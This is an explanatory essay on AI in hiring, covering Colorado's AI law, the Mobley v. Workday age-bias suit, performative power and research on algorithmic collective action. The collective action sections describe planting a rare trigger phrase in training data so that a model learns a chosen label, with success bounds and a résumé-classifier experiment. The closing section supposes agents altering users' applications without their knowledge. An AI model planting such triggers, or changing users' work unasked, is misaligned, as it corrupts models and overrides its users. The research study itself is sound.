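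Colorado's 2024 AI law was meant to give people similar rights in hiring, lending, insurance and other fields. As first passed, it required organizations to give the main reasons for an adverse decision, let people correct wrong data, and offer an appeal with human review where feasible. It also protected trade secrets. In August 2025, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 while they kept discussing a replacement, so the version that applies may differ from the one described here.

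### Mobley v. Workday

American job applicants have no right to an explanation, but they can sue for discrimination. Derek Mobley has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 and says that every employer rejected him. He sued Workday in 2023, arguing that its AI discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday sells the software but doesn't do the hiring, so the case also tests whether applicants can hold a vendor responsible.

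In May 2025, the judge let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the judge reasoned that they all share a central question, whether the AI puts older applicants at a disadvantage. Workday had objected that its software doesn't make recommendations and that employers use it in different ways. The judge found that the software could take part in the decision even if it never rejected anyone automatically. This early ruling applied what Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls a "low bar" and didn't decide whether the AI discriminates.

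The case has since survived two more challenges. In June 2026, the judge kept the California law claims because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. In July, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that applicants can bring this kind of age claim, according to Law360's case summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

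More than 15,000 people have joined the case against Workday. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group and to bar the plaintiffs from representing potentially millions of applicants in further claims about race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined, and that each employer decides whether to turn the features on. It says that applicants reported the same results from the 112 employers that had turned on one of the features as from nearly 500 that hadn't. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyze age, because the data contains no ages. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

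Workday's main argument is an example of how opacity can weaken a legal claim. To stay in the group, people have to show that the AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Applicants don't normally see whether that happened, so they depend on records that Workday and its customers hold. If those records are incomplete, some people may be unable to prove that the AI affected them even if it did.

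The suit has still led Workday to explain one tool, Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in a résumé with those in the job posting. It tells the employer whether the match is strong, good, fair or low, or that the result is pending or the application couldn't be scored. An applicant could use this to describe relevant skills more clearly, but still wouldn't know their own result. Courts can order companies to share trade secrets confidentially with the other side's lawyers and experts, so the people who joined the case may benefit from evidence they never see.

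### How much power a model gives a firm

A lawsuit can make a vendor change its model, but only by showing that it broke the law. People may also want to change a model that is lawful and simply bad for them. How much they can do depends partly on *performative power*, a firm's ability to change people's behavior through its model. It is the largest average change in people's data that the firm could cause with any model open to it:

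performative power = maximum over models f of the average of dist(z(u), z_f(u)) over people u

Here z(u) is a person's current data, z_f(u) is what that data would become if the firm deployed model f, and dist measures the difference between them.

In the running example of an employer with a single cutoff, people raise their scores by up to 2 units to pass. A cutoff of 0 raises scores by an average of 0.34 units, and a cutoff of 2 raises them by 0.61. The largest average increase, about 0.72, occurs at a cutoff of about 1.4 and is the employer's performative power. If only one applicant in ten would consider working there, its power is about 0.07. A vendor whose model screens for hundreds of employers could have nearly the full 0.72, even if each employer had very little power alone.

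Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect performative power to steering people to be more predictable, and suggest that measuring this power could help in antitrust investigations. To calculate it for a real vendor, investigators would need to know how applicants would respond to models the vendor has never used.

### How a small group can change a model

People can also influence a firm that trains its model on their data. In *algorithmic collective action*, members of a group agree to change their data in the same way so that the model learns something the group wants. Moritz Hardt, Eric Mazumdar, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Tijana Zrnic set out the theory in 2023. In the simplest strategy, members add a rare signal to their data, such as an unusual phrase, and pair it with the label they want. The model learns to connect the two, and the group succeeds to the extent that the model gives that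 label to anyone who adds the signal.

If the group makes up a share α of the training data, its success rate S is at least

S ≥ 1 − Δ × ξ × (1 − α)/α − ε/(1 − ε)

The number ξ (xi) is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal. Δ, which is at most 1, measures how strongly ordinary data with the signal favors a different label. ε is how far the trained model falls short of the best possible fit to its data.

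Suppose a freelance platform trains a model to label workers by skill. The table uses Δ = 1, the worst case, and ε = 0, which assumes a perfectly fitted model.

| Group's share of the data | Guaranteed success if 1 in 1,000 ordinary profiles has the signal | Guaranteed success if 1 in 100 does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | none |
| 0.5% | 80% | none |
| 1% | 90% | 1% |
| 5% | 98% | 81% |

A group of 1,000 people on a platform of 100,000 can get the label they want at least 90% of the time with the rarer signal, but they have almost no guarantee of getting it with the more common one. Choosing an unusual signal can therefore matter as much as recruiting members. The bound is a minimum, so a group may do better than the table shows.

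Hardt, Mazumdar and their coauthors tested the theory by training a language model more than 2,000 times on tens of thousands of résumés from an online job platform. The results closely matched the theory, and very small groups strongly influenced how the model classified skills.

Job applicants would find this strategy hard to copy because it changes labels as well as features. A worker who lists their own skills on a profile may control both, but an applicant can't record themselves as a successful hire. The 2023 paper also studies groups that change only their features. Members who already have the desired label add the signal, and the model learns to associate the signal with that label. In hiring, successful applicants would have to add a phrase to help people who are still looking for a job. Those applicants may have little reason to agree, especially if the people they help could later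 compete with them.

### What later studies add

The original bound assumes that one group acts alone and that all its members follow the strategy correctly. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) tested pairs of groups with different aims on language classification and recommendation tasks. In one case, a group's success rate fell from nearly 100% when it acted alone to nearly 25% when another group was active. This can happen even when the groups don't oppose each other.

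*Sync or Sink* (2025) extends the bounds to several groups and to noise, as when members apply the strategy imperfectly. It cites the economist Elinor Ostrom's observation that smaller groups with more similar members are better at overcoming obstacles to collective action. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) likewise gives each group its own size, strategy and measure of success. It assumes that every group starts as a random sample of the same population, which is unlikely to be true of, say, nurses and programmers.

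A group also has to decide whether a plan is worth trying before it knows what other groups will do. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues derive bounds that each group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others. The bounds held in tests with classifiers trained on edited synthetic and US Census data. In *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025), a group's members pool their data to plan a common strategy.

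Firms can make collective action harder, sometimes without intending to. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies firms that train models with *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a model, usually by adding random noise. This protects individuals but weakens the signal a group is trying to plant, so the group needs more members. A firm that notices a strange phrase in thousands of profiles could also delete it.

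All these studies used computer experiments in which researchers edited the data themselves. They show what a group could do if enough people took part, but not how to find those people or keep them involved.

### Who would coordinate people's AI agents

If a few companies supply most people's AI agents, recruiting members may stop being the main difficulty in collective action. What follows is conjecture, because the studies assume that groups choose their own strategies. A company whose agent writes 30% of all applications could change a phrase in all the applications it writes with a single update. That share is far larger than those of the groups in the table, and users wouldn't need to agree to the change or even know about it.

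The company would then have performative power of its own. It might use this power for its users, for example by having the agent list jobs by year instead of by month. If enough applications left out the months, a model retrained on them would be less likely to learn to penalize short career gaps. That could help many people without giving any of them a special advantage. But the company would still face conflicts of interest between rival applicants, and with any employers that buy its software.

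Users in such a group would have influence but little control over how it was used, and could leave only by switching agents. A union, a professional body or a disability organization could choose a strategy more openly and ask its members to opt in, much as applicants opted in to the Workday case. The organization would still need agents that accept instructions from someone other than their supplier. If the supplier refused, members would have to edit their applications by hand, and each would be tempted to leave the work to the others.
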